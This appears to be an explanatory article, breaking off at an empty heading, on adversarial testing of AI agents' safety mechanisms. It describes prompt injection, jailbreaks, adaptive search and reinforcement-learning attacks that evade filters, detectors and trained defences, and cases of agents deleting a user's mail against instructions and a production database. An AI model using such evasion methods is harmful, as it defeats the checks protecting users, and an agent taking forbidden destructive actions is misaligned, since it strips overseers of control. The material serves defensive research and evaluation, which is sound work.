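# Testing the safety mechanisms of AI agents against adversarial scenarios

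## Agents, their safety mechanisms and what a test suite is

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools to call and acts on what they return. The tools are ordinary software functions, such as one that searches a mailbox or one that pays an invoice. Agents can do damage with these tools, so developers add safety mechanisms to the agents. A safety mechanism is any addition to the model or the software around it that is meant to prevent a stated harm. An adversarial test suite is a set of test cases that testers choose because each is likely to make a safety mechanism fail.

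Adversarial testing of agents comes from computer security. Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf point out in *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) that a penetration test, unlike a list of vulnerabilities, produces evidence that an attacker with given abilities can exploit a weakness with real consequences. Little evidence of that kind is public for agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents and found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four.

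### A mail assistant

Agents usually run in a loop, which *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes step by step. The program around the model sends it the user's request, the conversation so far and a description of every available tool. The model returns either an answer in plain words or a request for a tool call, with the arguments filled in. If it returns a request, the program makes the call, adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. The loop ends when the model returns an answer instead of a request. Because the model only produces text and the program makes the calls, the program can refuse a call the model requests.

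Staufer and colleagues write that chatbots often cause harm when a person acts on their output, whereas agents can cause it directly. For example, suppose a mail assistant can read, send and delete messages, much like the one in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). A user asks it to summarize the week's messages about a project and send the summary to her manager. The assistant searches the mailbox, reads a dozen messages, writes the summary and calls the send tool. If a chatbot had misread the request, she would see the bad summary on her screen and could ignore it, but the assistant's mistake reaches her manager before she has seen it.

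Harm can accumulate over steps that each look acceptable, and *AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around such cases. The mail assistant can list old messages and mark duplicates without harm, and deleting the marked ones is what the user asked for. But if the rule for spotting duplicates is too loose, these steps empty a folder, and a later step that clears the trash makes the loss permanent.

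### What each mechanism inspects, and when

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) divides the mechanisms into model-level, user-level and system-level defences, while *AutoDojo* (2026) sorts them by where in the loop they intervene. The mechanisms are easier to understand by following one incoming message through the mail assistant.

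The earliest intervention is to train the model, before it receives any messages, to follow its user and ignore instructions that appear in outside material. SecAlign, one of the methods that *AgentDyn* (2026) reviews, uses preference optimization to teach the model to favour responses that answer the user's query over responses that obey the outside text. This training makes the model less likely to obey such text, but it does not inspect anything at run time.

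When the message arrives, the program can label it before passing it to the model. Microsoft (2025) uses Spotlighting, which puts random markers around outside text, inserts a special character between its words, or encodes the whole text. The model's standing instructions then tell it not to obey anything inside the marked material. Other developers repeat the user's request after each tool result, but all of these methods depend on the model complying.

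A classifier filter is a separate model that reads the incoming text first and estimates whether it contains an attack. Microsoft's Prompt Shields, for example, is trained on known attack techniques. When it detects an attack, the application blocks the text or takes another defensive step. DataFilter, which *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (2026) describes, removes the suspicious part and lets the rest through. Filters can miss attacks and can also flag harmless text, such as a computer security newsletter that contains all the trigger words but no attack. The makers of the PIGuard filter released a set of such harmless prompts to measure false alarms.

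After the model reads the message and requests a call, a tool-layer check can inspect the request before the program executes it. An allowlist limits the addresses the assistant may write to. A scoped credential lets it read the mailbox but not delete from it, whatever the model requests. A cap might stop it after twenty deletions in an hour. These checks don't depend on why the model made the request, so they can catch mistakes as well as attacks if the limits are set correctly.

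User confirmation happens at the same moment, with a person making the decision. In Outlook, Microsoft's Copilot drafts a message, and the user must approve and send it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people will approve unsafe actions. If a mail assistant asks for approval forty times a day, its user will soon click yes without reading.

In data-flow tracking, the program labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and checks them against a policy before every tool call. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies the idea to a command shell, gives the standard definition for integrity. It uses two labels, trusted ($T$) and untrusted ($U$), with $T \sqsubseteq U$, and combined data takes the least upper bound of its parts' labels. Since $T \sqcup U = U$, a summary that includes one untrusted message is itself untrusted. For confidentiality,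 Costa and colleagues describe a label that is the set of people who may read the data, and combining data intersects these sets. If one message is open to Ana and Ben and another to Ben and Carla, only Ben may read a summary of both, and a policy that requires every recipient to have permission will stop the agent from sending it to Ana.

Isolation keeps untrusted text away from the part of the agent that chooses actions. In the plan-then-execute design, the model fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. In the dual-model design, one model plans and calls the tools but never reads untrusted text, and a second model reads the text but has no tools. Planning first still leaves a gap. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a user wants today's schedule sent to his boss. A planted calendar entry cannot change the recipient, who is already set in the plan, but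 it can rewrite the body of the email.

Microsoft separates probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which rule out a particular attack by design. Training, labels and classifiers are probabilistic. Credentials and data-flow policies can guarantee protection, but only against the harm the designer anticipated, and only if the policy is correct and the code enforces it.

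### Three sources of harm

Which of these can help depends on where the harm comes from. Sometimes the user is the attacker. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make a model do what its developer forbids, such as having the mail assistant send fraudulent invoices to hundreds of strangers. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026), a study of agents that operate phones, tests them on harmful requests that come straight from the user. The safe outcome in those tests is a refusal, because the user's own goal is harmful.

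In a prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who hides instructions in material that the agent reads and may mistake for its user's instructions. Meta's example is a spam message that leads the assistant to gather private mail and forward it to the attacker. The user has done nothing wrong and may not notice the attack. Usage of the term varies. *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) treats jailbreaks as direct attacks and injections through outside content as indirect ones, while Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use "prompt injection" for both. The distinction is worth keeping because a mechanism that screens incoming mail won't catch a harmful request typed by the user.

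An agent can also cause harm when there is no attacker. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, described connecting OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to her mailbox. She had told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval, but it began deleting emails and continued after she told it to stop. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the same workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox. In a post that Willison reproduced on his weblog, Yue explained that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the agent condenses its conversation history to fit the model's limit, and that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. Accounts of the damage differ. Goldman reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox; *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) says it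 deleted more than 200 emails; and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records an attempt to delete.

A filter for injected instructions would have found nothing to flag in that mailbox, because the agent deleted the mail without any such instructions. A credential without deletion rights would have prevented the loss. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent also deleted a company's production database with no attacker involved.

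### Scenarios, controls and suites

A scenario is one test case, made up of an environment, a task, a hazard or attack, and a rule for deciding whether harm occurred. For Yue's case, the environment could be a mailbox of several thousand invented messages, and the task would be to suggest deletions and wait for approval. The hazard is the size of the mailbox, which forces compaction. The rule could be a few lines of code that compare the mailbox before and after the run and report harm if any message was deleted without approval. Code that checks for harm by inspecting the final files, records or messages is called a state check.

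A matched control is a copy of a scenario that lacks only the hazard or attack under test. Wang and colleagues rebuild reported incidents as tests, and their control for an injection replaces the planted text with neutral text of equal length. If the assistant does the same damage in the control, the planted text did not cause it. Yue's test inbox was accidentally close to a control. It was apparently too small to trigger compaction, so weeks of good behaviour there did not show what would happen when compaction occurred.

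Every scenario also rests on a threat model, which states who or what may cause the harm, what they know, what they can change and what resources they have. Costa and colleagues assume that the user and the tool descriptions can be trusted, and that an attacker can alter data that tools fetch from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. Because the user is trusted, passing a test under these assumptions is no evidence that an agent resists jailbreaks. Threat models also differ in how many attempts they allow. Some attackers get only one, while others can revise an attack until it works (an adaptive attack).

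*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) builds a test suite from four simulated environments, one of them an office with mail, a calendar and a cloud drive. It pairs every user task in an environment with every attacker goal there. The office has 40 tasks and 6 goals, which makes 240 cases, and the four environments together have 629. The usual score is the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts, or of scenarios, in which the attacker reaches the goal. These two rates can differ widely. If testers make ten attempts at each of ten scenarios and one attempt succeeds in each, the rate is 10 percent of attempts but 100 percent of scenarios. Careful testers also keep some held-out scenarios, which the people who build or tune the mechanism have never seen.

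The same scenarios can serve as a benchmark that ranks models by running each one on the same tasks. Testing a safety mechanism instead requires changing the mechanism while keeping the model fixed, so guidance written for capability benchmarks only partly applies. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), best-practice advice from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a body of nine countries and the European Union, excludes both safeguard testing and agent evaluations from its scope.

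Red-teaming is more open-ended. NIST, the US standards agency, defines it in its glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* as a structured search for an AI system's weak points, often in a controlled setting and with the developers' help. Red-teamers can choose their next attack based on what they just found, so they may discover failures that nobody had listed. Because the attacks vary, comparing the number of findings before and after a fix is a poor measure of whether the fix worked. Red-teamers' attacks can later become test scenarios. For example, Microsoft ran a public contest to break injection defences, with more than 800 participants, and released the resulting collection of over 370,000 prompts.

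In a bug bounty, a company pays outsiders for individual flaws they find, on terms it sets. OpenAI (2026) accepts reports of prompt injections that hijack a user's agent if the behaviour reproduces at least half the time. An attack that works one time in five falls below that threshold, although a stranger who can send the mail assistant five messages might still succeed with it. OpenAI's public safety programme also excludes jailbreaks.

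### Runs with the mechanism and runs without it

Suppose a developer adds a classifier filter to the mail assistant, runs it 100 times on messages with planted instructions, and finds that it forwards private mail in 6 of the runs. She may want to announce that the filter stopped 94 attacks. The model might have ignored most of them anyway. The filter's effect is the difference between two harm rates on the same scenarios,

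$$\text{effect} = p_{\text{harm, without mechanism}} - p_{\text{harm, with mechanism}},$$

and she cannot calculate it until she has run the assistant with the filter off. The figures below are invented, and include the matched control.

| | Filter off | Filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Message with planted instructions | 30 of 100 runs forward private mail | 6 of 100 runs forward private mail |
| Same message with neutral text | 1 of 100 forwards private mail; 90 finish the task | 0 of 100 forward private mail; 75 finish the task |

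In the top row, the filter prevents harm in 24 of 100 runs. In the left-hand column, the planted text accounts for about 29 of the 30 harmful runs, and the assistant's own errors account for the other one. In the bottom row, the filter reduces the number of finished tasks by 15, presumably because it blocks harmless messages. The top row doesn't measure this loss, so a filter that blocked all mail would score perfectly there.

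Published results should be read the same way. Debenedetti and colleagues tested 2024 models and found that attacks succeeded in under 25 percent of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8 percent once a separate attack detector was added. Attacks therefore failed in 92 percent of cases with the detector, but more than 75 percent had already failed without it, so the detector accounts for at most 17 percentage points.

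Switching off part of a mechanism can also show which part stops attacks. FIDES, an agent design by Costa and colleagues, stopped every injection attack in AgentDojo when its data-flow policies were on. With the policy checks off, practical attacks succeeded, as they did against the other designs, even though FIDES could still hide untrusted data from the model. The hiding mechanism alone lowered the agent's usefulness by 6.3 percent compared with a basic design.

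Both sets of runs need the same model and the same tasks, and each task needs to be repeated because a model's output varies from run to run. If a developer changes the model along with the mechanism, attacks may fail only because the new model is less capable, and the developer can mistake this for safety. Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, possibly because the weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task even when the injection had worked.

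## Why a plausible explanation is not enough

A developer who adds a filter to the mail assistant can usually explain why it should work. Planted instructions cause the harm, the filter removes planted instructions, and it removed all the ones she tried. Written out in full, her argument is:

1. The mechanism addresses the cause of the harm.
2. No route to the harm leads around the mechanism.
3. The mechanism stopped the examples its authors tried.
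4. Therefore the mechanism works.

This is a reasonable way to decide which mechanisms to build, but a poor basis for relying on one, because any of its premises could be false.

### The argument applied to the mail assistant

The filter may address the wrong cause, as it would have in Summer Yue's mailbox, which contained no planted text. Even when there is an attacker, the filter may detect only wording that resembles known attacks. The harm happens because the model acts on a stranger's text, and a planted message that reads like an ordinary office request exploits the same weakness without that wording.

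Attackers may also find ways around the filter. If it checks only incoming mail, it misses attachments, calendar entries and notes that the assistant saved earlier. Other attacks succeed because the mechanism itself makes mistakes. The first version of the jailbreak defence in *A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) used a classifier to score each request and protected only against the risky ones, to spare harmless users protection they didn't need. But the classifier labelled 116 of 300 harmful requests as safe, and those 116 produced 73 percent of the successful attacks. The researchers then removed the classifier and applied the protection to every request.

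Their revised design shows how little their own examples can prove. On one model, Qwen2.5-7B, it cut the success rate of 300 fixed harmful prompts from 34.0 percent to 9.7 percent. When Bayoumi and colleagues gave an attacker up to ten attempts at each of the same 300 goals, the attacker succeeded on 45.0 percent of them despite the defence. The defence still helped, since the attacker succeeded on 74.3 percent without it, but 9.7 percent was far too low an estimate of what a persistent attacker could do.

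The underlying problem is one of logic. Let $A$ be all the attacks that the threat model allows, and let $T$ be the much smaller set that the authors tried. Then

$$\forall a \in T:\ \text{stopped}(a) \quad \not\Rightarrow \quad \forall a \in A:\ \text{stopped}(a).$$

The premise that no route leads around the mechanism is supposed to close this gap, but it is itself a claim about everything in $A$. Often its only support is that the people making it couldn't think of a route. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) points out that an attacker needs to find only one way past a defence, whereas a defender has to show that there are none.

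### Kerckhoffs's principle

Cryptographers were already facing this problem in 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. People can replace a stolen key quickly, but replacing the whole system is slow and expensive.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, apply the same assumption to defences for language models. Their attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power, so that the result reflects the strength of the defence rather than the tester's limited knowledge or computing power. They allow a defence to depend on a computation that is infeasible, as cryptography does, but a defence that a cluster of ordinary graphics processors can break in 24 hours doesn't qualify.

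Suppose the mail filter works only because outsiders don't know which phrasings it catches. An attacker can install the same assistant, send it test messages and learn what gets through. The developer can't then change the filter's blind spots as she would change a password. A credential without deletion rights is much safer, because even an attacker who knows exactly how it works can't make the assistant delete anything with it.

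### The defences against adversarial images

Machine-learning researchers learned this lesson from image classifiers. An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier mislabels it. Attackers usually find the alteration by using the network's gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to make an error more likely. They change the pixels slightly, recalculate the gradient and repeat.

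Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten methods for detecting images altered to fool a classifier, and evaded all ten. Two of the methods trained a neural network to recognize altered images. They caught nearly all the images made with older attacks, and about 98 percent of handwritten digits altered by a newer attack that was not designed to evade the detector. But when Carlini and Wagner modified the newer attack to fool both the classifier and the detector, it succeeded every time, with alterations only about 10 percent larger.

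One of the ten defences was harder to beat. It ran the classifier many times with random parts switched off and flagged any image on which the answers varied. Carlini and Wagner designed an attack for it, but the detector still caught 60 percent of the images, which made the defence look fairly robust. They then worked out why the attack was performing badly, rewrote its objective, and fooled the detector 98 percent of the time. They called this defence the only one of the ten that was "not completely broken", because it forced the attacker to make larger changes, though on colour photographs these were still invisible.

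A year later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, whose designers claimed they could withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which the researchers called obfuscated gradients, but the mislabelled images still existed. The researchers approximated or averaged the gradient instead, and defeated six of the seven completely and one partly. One of the six resized and padded each picture at random. Its designers had dismissed a stronger attack as computationally impossible. They reported 32.8 percent accuracy under the strongest attack they ran, but Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy to zero.

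The claims made for the other two defences held up. Both defences involved training the network on adversarial images. For one of them, the claim was only about 15 percent accuracy under attack, because its designers had already tested it with a strong method. So adversarial testing can support a defence as well as discredit one, although the supported claim may be modest.

By 2020, nearly all new image defences came with adaptive tests by their own designers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) chose thirteen of these defences from three major conferences to cover a range of ideas, and circumvented them all. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that beat an earlier defence without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks were usually simpler than the designers' own and often targeted only one or two parts of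 a complicated defence.

The failures in all three studies have the same cause. Designers tested their defences against attacks that weren't properly adapted to them, and mistook the attacks' low success rates for robustness. The samples weren't random, so they can't be used to estimate what share of all image defences would fail. They do show that a defence can fail even when it has a good explanation, has been accepted by expert reviewers and has been tested adaptively by its designers.

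Nasr and colleagues note that gradient methods, unlike in attacks on image models, are still unreliable against language models, and that skilled people often find better attacks. The same researchers still got past twelve defences. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, which now looks too strong. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an automated attacker that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. A filter in ordinary code that checked each response before delivery leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

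### Guarantees built into the design

The best objection to generalizing from the broken defences is that most of them tried to make a neural network recognize or resist attacks. We may learn little from the failures of classifiers about a mechanism that makes a harmful action impossible by construction. Athalye and colleagues themselves left two defences with provable claims out of their study.

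CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines the dual-model design with data-flow tracking. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) explain how it works in *CaMeLoT*. The planning model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, and the second model supplies the program with values from the outside material, such as a name or a summary. An interpreter runs the program and tracks the data by labelling each value with its sources and permitted readers.

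For the weekly summary, the mail assistant's program would search the mailbox, have the second model summarize the results, and send the summary to the manager. A planted message can't add a step that forwards private mail, because the planning model never reads the message. If the program contains a choice between two steps, outside text may affect which one runs, but it can't create a third. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) calls this property control-flow integrity. The message can still distort the summary, so CaMeL's policies limit where such data may go.

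The guarantee needs several things to be true:

- **The trusted inputs deserve trust.** CaMeL trusts the user's request, the system's own instructions and the output of some tools. If the user pastes a stranger's text into her request, the planning model will read it as hers.
- **The interpreter tracks every flow of information.** Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found that CaMeL's labels missed information revealed by a step the program skipped. They also found that a retry loop outside the tracked code could leak a secret one bit at a time.
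- **The task doesn't hand control to outside text.** If a user tells her agent to pay whatever a file says, an attacker who rewrites the file gets paid. CaMeL's designers place this case outside their threat model.

A guarantee that holds for one agent may also not hold for several working together. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents, each protected by CaMeL. One read a database, one sent messages and one coordinated the other two. Planted text passed through the first two stages as untrusted data. The coordinating agent then included it in a request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as trusted and sent applicants' details to an outsider.

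The researchers also ran AgentDojo's attacks on teams of agents with five different models. Attacks succeeded in 12.9 percent of cases on average without CaMeL, and in 0.2 percent with CaMeL on every agent. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions about what users can ask for, any team protected this way that reads untrusted data can let that data alter an agent's plan. Every attack that succeeded against CaMeL used this weakness. Someone who saw only the 0.2 percent figure would probably have passed the design anyway. A revised design that keeps instructions and data in separate channels between agents stopped all of these attacks. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so its results can't be used to measure what either design adds.

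Enforcing the guarantee can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. When Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, its policies blocked every attack in the runs that finished. But with no attack present, turning the policies on cut completed tasks from 32 of 48 runs to 18 with GPT-5.2, and from 34 to 18 with another model. CaMeL's designers, using a different model and the wider benchmark, had reported a much smaller loss, with 77 percent of tasks completed against 84 percent for an undefended agent.

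Progent guarantees something narrower. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, place a policy between the agent and its tools, with rules about which tools it may call and with what arguments. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and may propose changes as the agent learns more. If $A(P)$ is the set of calls that policy $P$ allows, a program called a solver checks whether a proposed policy $P'$ satisfies

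$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

If it does, the new policy only narrows what the agent may do, and Progent applies it automatically. Otherwise the change needs approval.

In the paper's example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks listed in an email from Alice. The request doesn't specify that these tasks involve reading recent mail and posting to Slack, so the agent needs approval to gain those tools. One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox. Even if that instruction leads the model that writes the policy to add permission to send email, the solver will identify the addition as an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

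The guarantee is only that permissions never grow without approval. The first policy may still be wrong, and the approver may miss a dangerous request. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) similarly notes that hand-written policies can contain errors or leave things out. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks on the text of an agent's answers and attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires, such as steering the agent towards one of several valid products.

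In Progent's best-known result, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 39.9 percent to 1.0 percent. The system approved every policy expansion automatically in that experiment, a setting Shi and colleagues chose to imitate a careless user. Progent's guarantee places no limit on approved expansions, so the figure mostly reflects how well a language model wrote the policies. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, the attack success rate was zero.

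A defence can also stop working when someone rebuilds it for a different setting. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central principle of CaMeL to agents that run shell commands. Neither adaptation reduced attacks by an amount the researchers could distinguish from chance, in 200 test cases for each combination of model and defence. The researchers limit this conclusion to their own adaptations, so it doesn't refute the original systems. But it does mean that a developer can't get CaMeL's guarantee just by copying its general approach.

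### Testing a mechanism that has a guarantee

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, June 2026) calls systems such as CaMeL and Progent out-of-band defences because they enforce rules outside the model. The researchers favour this approach, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds its own security tools on it. They still ask for adaptive tests, because most of the headline results come from attacks written before the defence existed. Progent's designers tried some adaptive attacks on their own system, but nobody has applied a common, independent test to all these defences.

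It may seem odd to attack a rule that code enforces exactly. An attacker can't talk a permission check into making an exception. But he can look for a harmful action that the rules allow, or go after whatever supplies the rules with information. The protocol of Narisetty and colleagues therefore gives the attacker full knowledge of the policy and includes four kinds of attack:

- optimizing the wording of an attack against the defence actually in use
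- making untrusted data appear to come from a trusted source
- persuading the user to approve a harmful action
- looking for information that leaks through side channels, such as errors

Testers record how often a harmful action occurs, how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes, how often it asks for approval, and how much extra computation it needs. The approval count matters because a system can look secure by pushing every hard decision onto its user.

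Athalye and colleagues recommend that testers who try several attacks judge each case by the attack that worked best on it. Suppose one attack succeeds on half of the mail assistant's scenarios and another succeeds on the other half. Reporting either attack alone gives a success rate of 50 percent, but an attacker who can choose between them for each scenario succeeds on all of them.

Narisetty and colleagues ran part of their protocol on Progent, with a small open model as the agent and eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo environments. Progent reduced attack success from 25.8 percent to 4.2 percent, averaged over three runs. An adaptive attack, which tried to get the policy-writing model to permit a harmful call, succeeded in 2.6 percent of cases.

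That is encouraging, but the adaptive attack did worse than the ordinary one, which suggests it was weak. The researchers think the wording meant to reassure the policy-writing model also made the agent less likely to follow the attacker's instructions. They used a single hand-written template and did not try attacks that use only permitted actions. In one of the three environments, no attack had worked even without Progent, so the results there could not show any benefit. With Progent, the agent completed 27.1 percent of its tasks under attack, compared with 45.2 percent without it, and the system made about fifteen times as many model calls.

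### Is adversarial testing becoming more common?

Official bodies now ask developers for this kind of evidence. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) asks them to state what their safeguards must prevent, gather evidence that the safeguards prevent it, explain why that evidence is sufficient, and plan to reassess the safeguards after release. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) asks developers of the most advanced models for safety measures that hold up under adversarial pressure, including jailbreaks. Both documents are mainly about models and give less guidance on the permission checks and data-flow policies around an agent.

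It is harder to tell whether developers test this way more often than they used to. Tramèr and colleagues estimated that the share of image defences with adaptive tests rose from close to zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. That progress did not automatically carry over to language models. In 2025 Nasr and colleagues judged adaptive evaluation of language-model defences to be worse than it had been for adversarial machine learning a decade earlier. Researchers and officials increasingly call for adversarial testing of agents' safety mechanisms, but no comparable count seems to exist of how often developers do it. The AI Agent Index covers a single point in time, so it can't show a trend.

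## Fixed attack sets and attackers who adapt

The developer of the mail filter could test it on 500 injection messages from a public collection to see how it handles existing attacks. She could instead hire someone to rewrite a single message until it gets past the filter, to see how hard it is to write a new attack that works.

In a static test, the attacker writes every attack in advance and changes nothing in response to the mechanism. In an adaptive test, the attacker learns something about the mechanism, from its design or from its responses, and revises the attack until it succeeds or the budget runs out. Both kinds of attacker can change only what the threat model allows, such as the text of an incoming message. Written as rates, the two tests are

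$$\text{static} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \mathbf{1}[a_s \text{ succeeds}], \qquad \text{adaptive} = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S}\ \max_{1 \le i \le b} \mathbf{1}[a_{s,i} \text{ succeeds}].$$

Here $S$ is the set of scenarios, $a_s$ is the attack written in advance for scenario $s$, and $a_{s,i}$ is the $i$-th of $b$ attempts, which may depend on the results of the earlier ones. The adaptive attacker therefore gets more attempts and can learn from them. Even without learning, more attempts can greatly raise the chance of success. If a fixed attack works in 3 percent of independent runs, the chance that it works at least once in ten is $1 - 0.97^{10}$, or about 26 percent. To measure the effect of learning, a tester should let the static attacker repeat attempts too.

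An attacker can also know a defence's design without adapting to it. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) assumes that even a static attacker knows how the defence works, but never queries the agent. By contrast, the attacker in *AutoDojo* adapts without knowing which defence the agent has, or whether it has one.

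### Propose, score, select, update

Nasr and colleagues describe adaptive attacks as a loop of four steps. An attacker targeting the mail assistant would propose several planted messages, score each by how close the assistant came to forwarding private mail, select the most promising, and update how they write the next batch. Scoring is the hardest step to get right. An attacker who learns only whether each attempt succeeded cannot tell from a long run of failures what to change. In their search attack, the researchers had a second model read the agent's output and rate each attempt from 1 to 10.

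They ran the loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods calculate which changes in wording would make the harmful output more likely. This is hard with text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount as he can a pixel.
- Reinforcement learning trains a model to write attacks. For each test case, the model ran 32 sessions of five attempts, and training then favoured the kind of writing that had scored best.
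- Search keeps a pool of attacks and has a language model rewrite the better ones. The researchers allowed up to 800 queries to the agent for each scenario.
- Human red-teaming leaves the rewriting to people. More than 500 took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes, and they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it ran.

The choice among these depends partly on the attacker's access to the model. With white-box access, the attacker has the model's parameters and internal states and can calculate gradients. At the middle level, the attacker can send inputs and see the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs. At the lowest level, the attacker sees only the final output. Search, reinforcement learning and people can all work at this level, so keeping a model's parameters secret doesn't prevent adaptive attacks.

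### Twelve defences

In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues reported adaptive attacks on twelve published defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the twelve.

Three of the defences change the prompt. Spotlighting marks outside text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after it. The fixed attacks that come with AgentDojo succeeded against these two as little as 1 percent of the time, while the search attack succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. The third, RPO, adds wording optimized to prevent jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98 percent of the time, and the gradient attack 96 percent.

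Another three defences train the model itself. MetaSecAlign, a successor to SecAlign, had a reported attack success rate of 2 percent on AgentDojo, but attacks using search raised it to 96 percent. Circuit Breakers, a jailbreak defence, failed every time, as did StruQ, which trains a model to keep instructions separate from data.

Four of the defenses are filters. Search succeeded in at least about 90 percent of cases against Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor. PIGuard did best, but search still succeeded against it in 71 percent of cases. Many of the successful attacks contained nothing obviously harmful and no clear attempt to override the user, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of ordinary text.

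The last two defenses rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel prompts a detector model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the key doesn't come back. Reinforcement learning found text that made the detector repeat the key but still switched the model to the attacker's task, which it performed with over 80 percent accuracy. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the same tool calls appear, it treats them as caused by outside text. On one model, a search-based attack succeeded in 76 percent of cases when the attacker knew nothing about MELON, and in 95 percent when the attacker knew its design.

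These rates can't rank the twelve defences. The researchers mostly followed each original paper's own test, so an attack on StruQ succeeds if the model prints a chosen phrase, while an attack on Spotlighting has to make an agent misuse a tool. The AgentDojo results for a single model allow a closer comparison. These are for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Fixed attack succeeds | Search succeeds | Tasks completed without an attack | Median queries to first success |
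|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 74% | 13 |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 75% | 14 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 73% | 14 |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 72% | 21 |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 59% | 22 |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 39% | 30 |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 58% | 20 |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 39% | 46 |

Several of the defences hardly helped even against the fixed attack. Spotlighting reduced the attack's success rate from 30 to 28 percent. The much-quoted 1 percent comes from a run where the agent used MetaSecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. The fixed attack succeeded against that model only 5 percent of the time even with no other defence.

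A developer who tested only with the fixed attack would probably choose PIGuard or MELON, since both stopped it completely. But attacks found by search succeeded in 71 percent of scenarios against PIGuard and 89 percent against MELON. PIGuard still protected the agent in the other 29 percent, where attacks succeeded without the defense, but the agent completed little more than half as many ordinary tasks as it did without PIGuard.

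GPT-5 Mini was harder to attack. The fixed attack never worked on it, with or without a defence. Search succeeded in 75 percent of scenarios without a defence and in 47 to 81 percent with one. The researchers believe a larger budget would raise these rates too, but they didn't test this.

They also compared people with the search program on 29 scenarios that both had attacked. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the program succeeded in 69 percent. The comparison isn't fair, because it matches as many as several hundred people against a single run of the program. Of the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the program. The crowd's advantage therefore came at least partly from its size and variety, so a developer who hires one red-teamer shouldn't expect the same result.

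Nasr and colleagues left out designs such as CaMeL, which fix the agent's plan before it reads outside text, because the designs themselves would have blocked their attacks in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results therefore apply to defences that rely on a model to recognize or resist an attack.

### Attackers with less money and less knowledge

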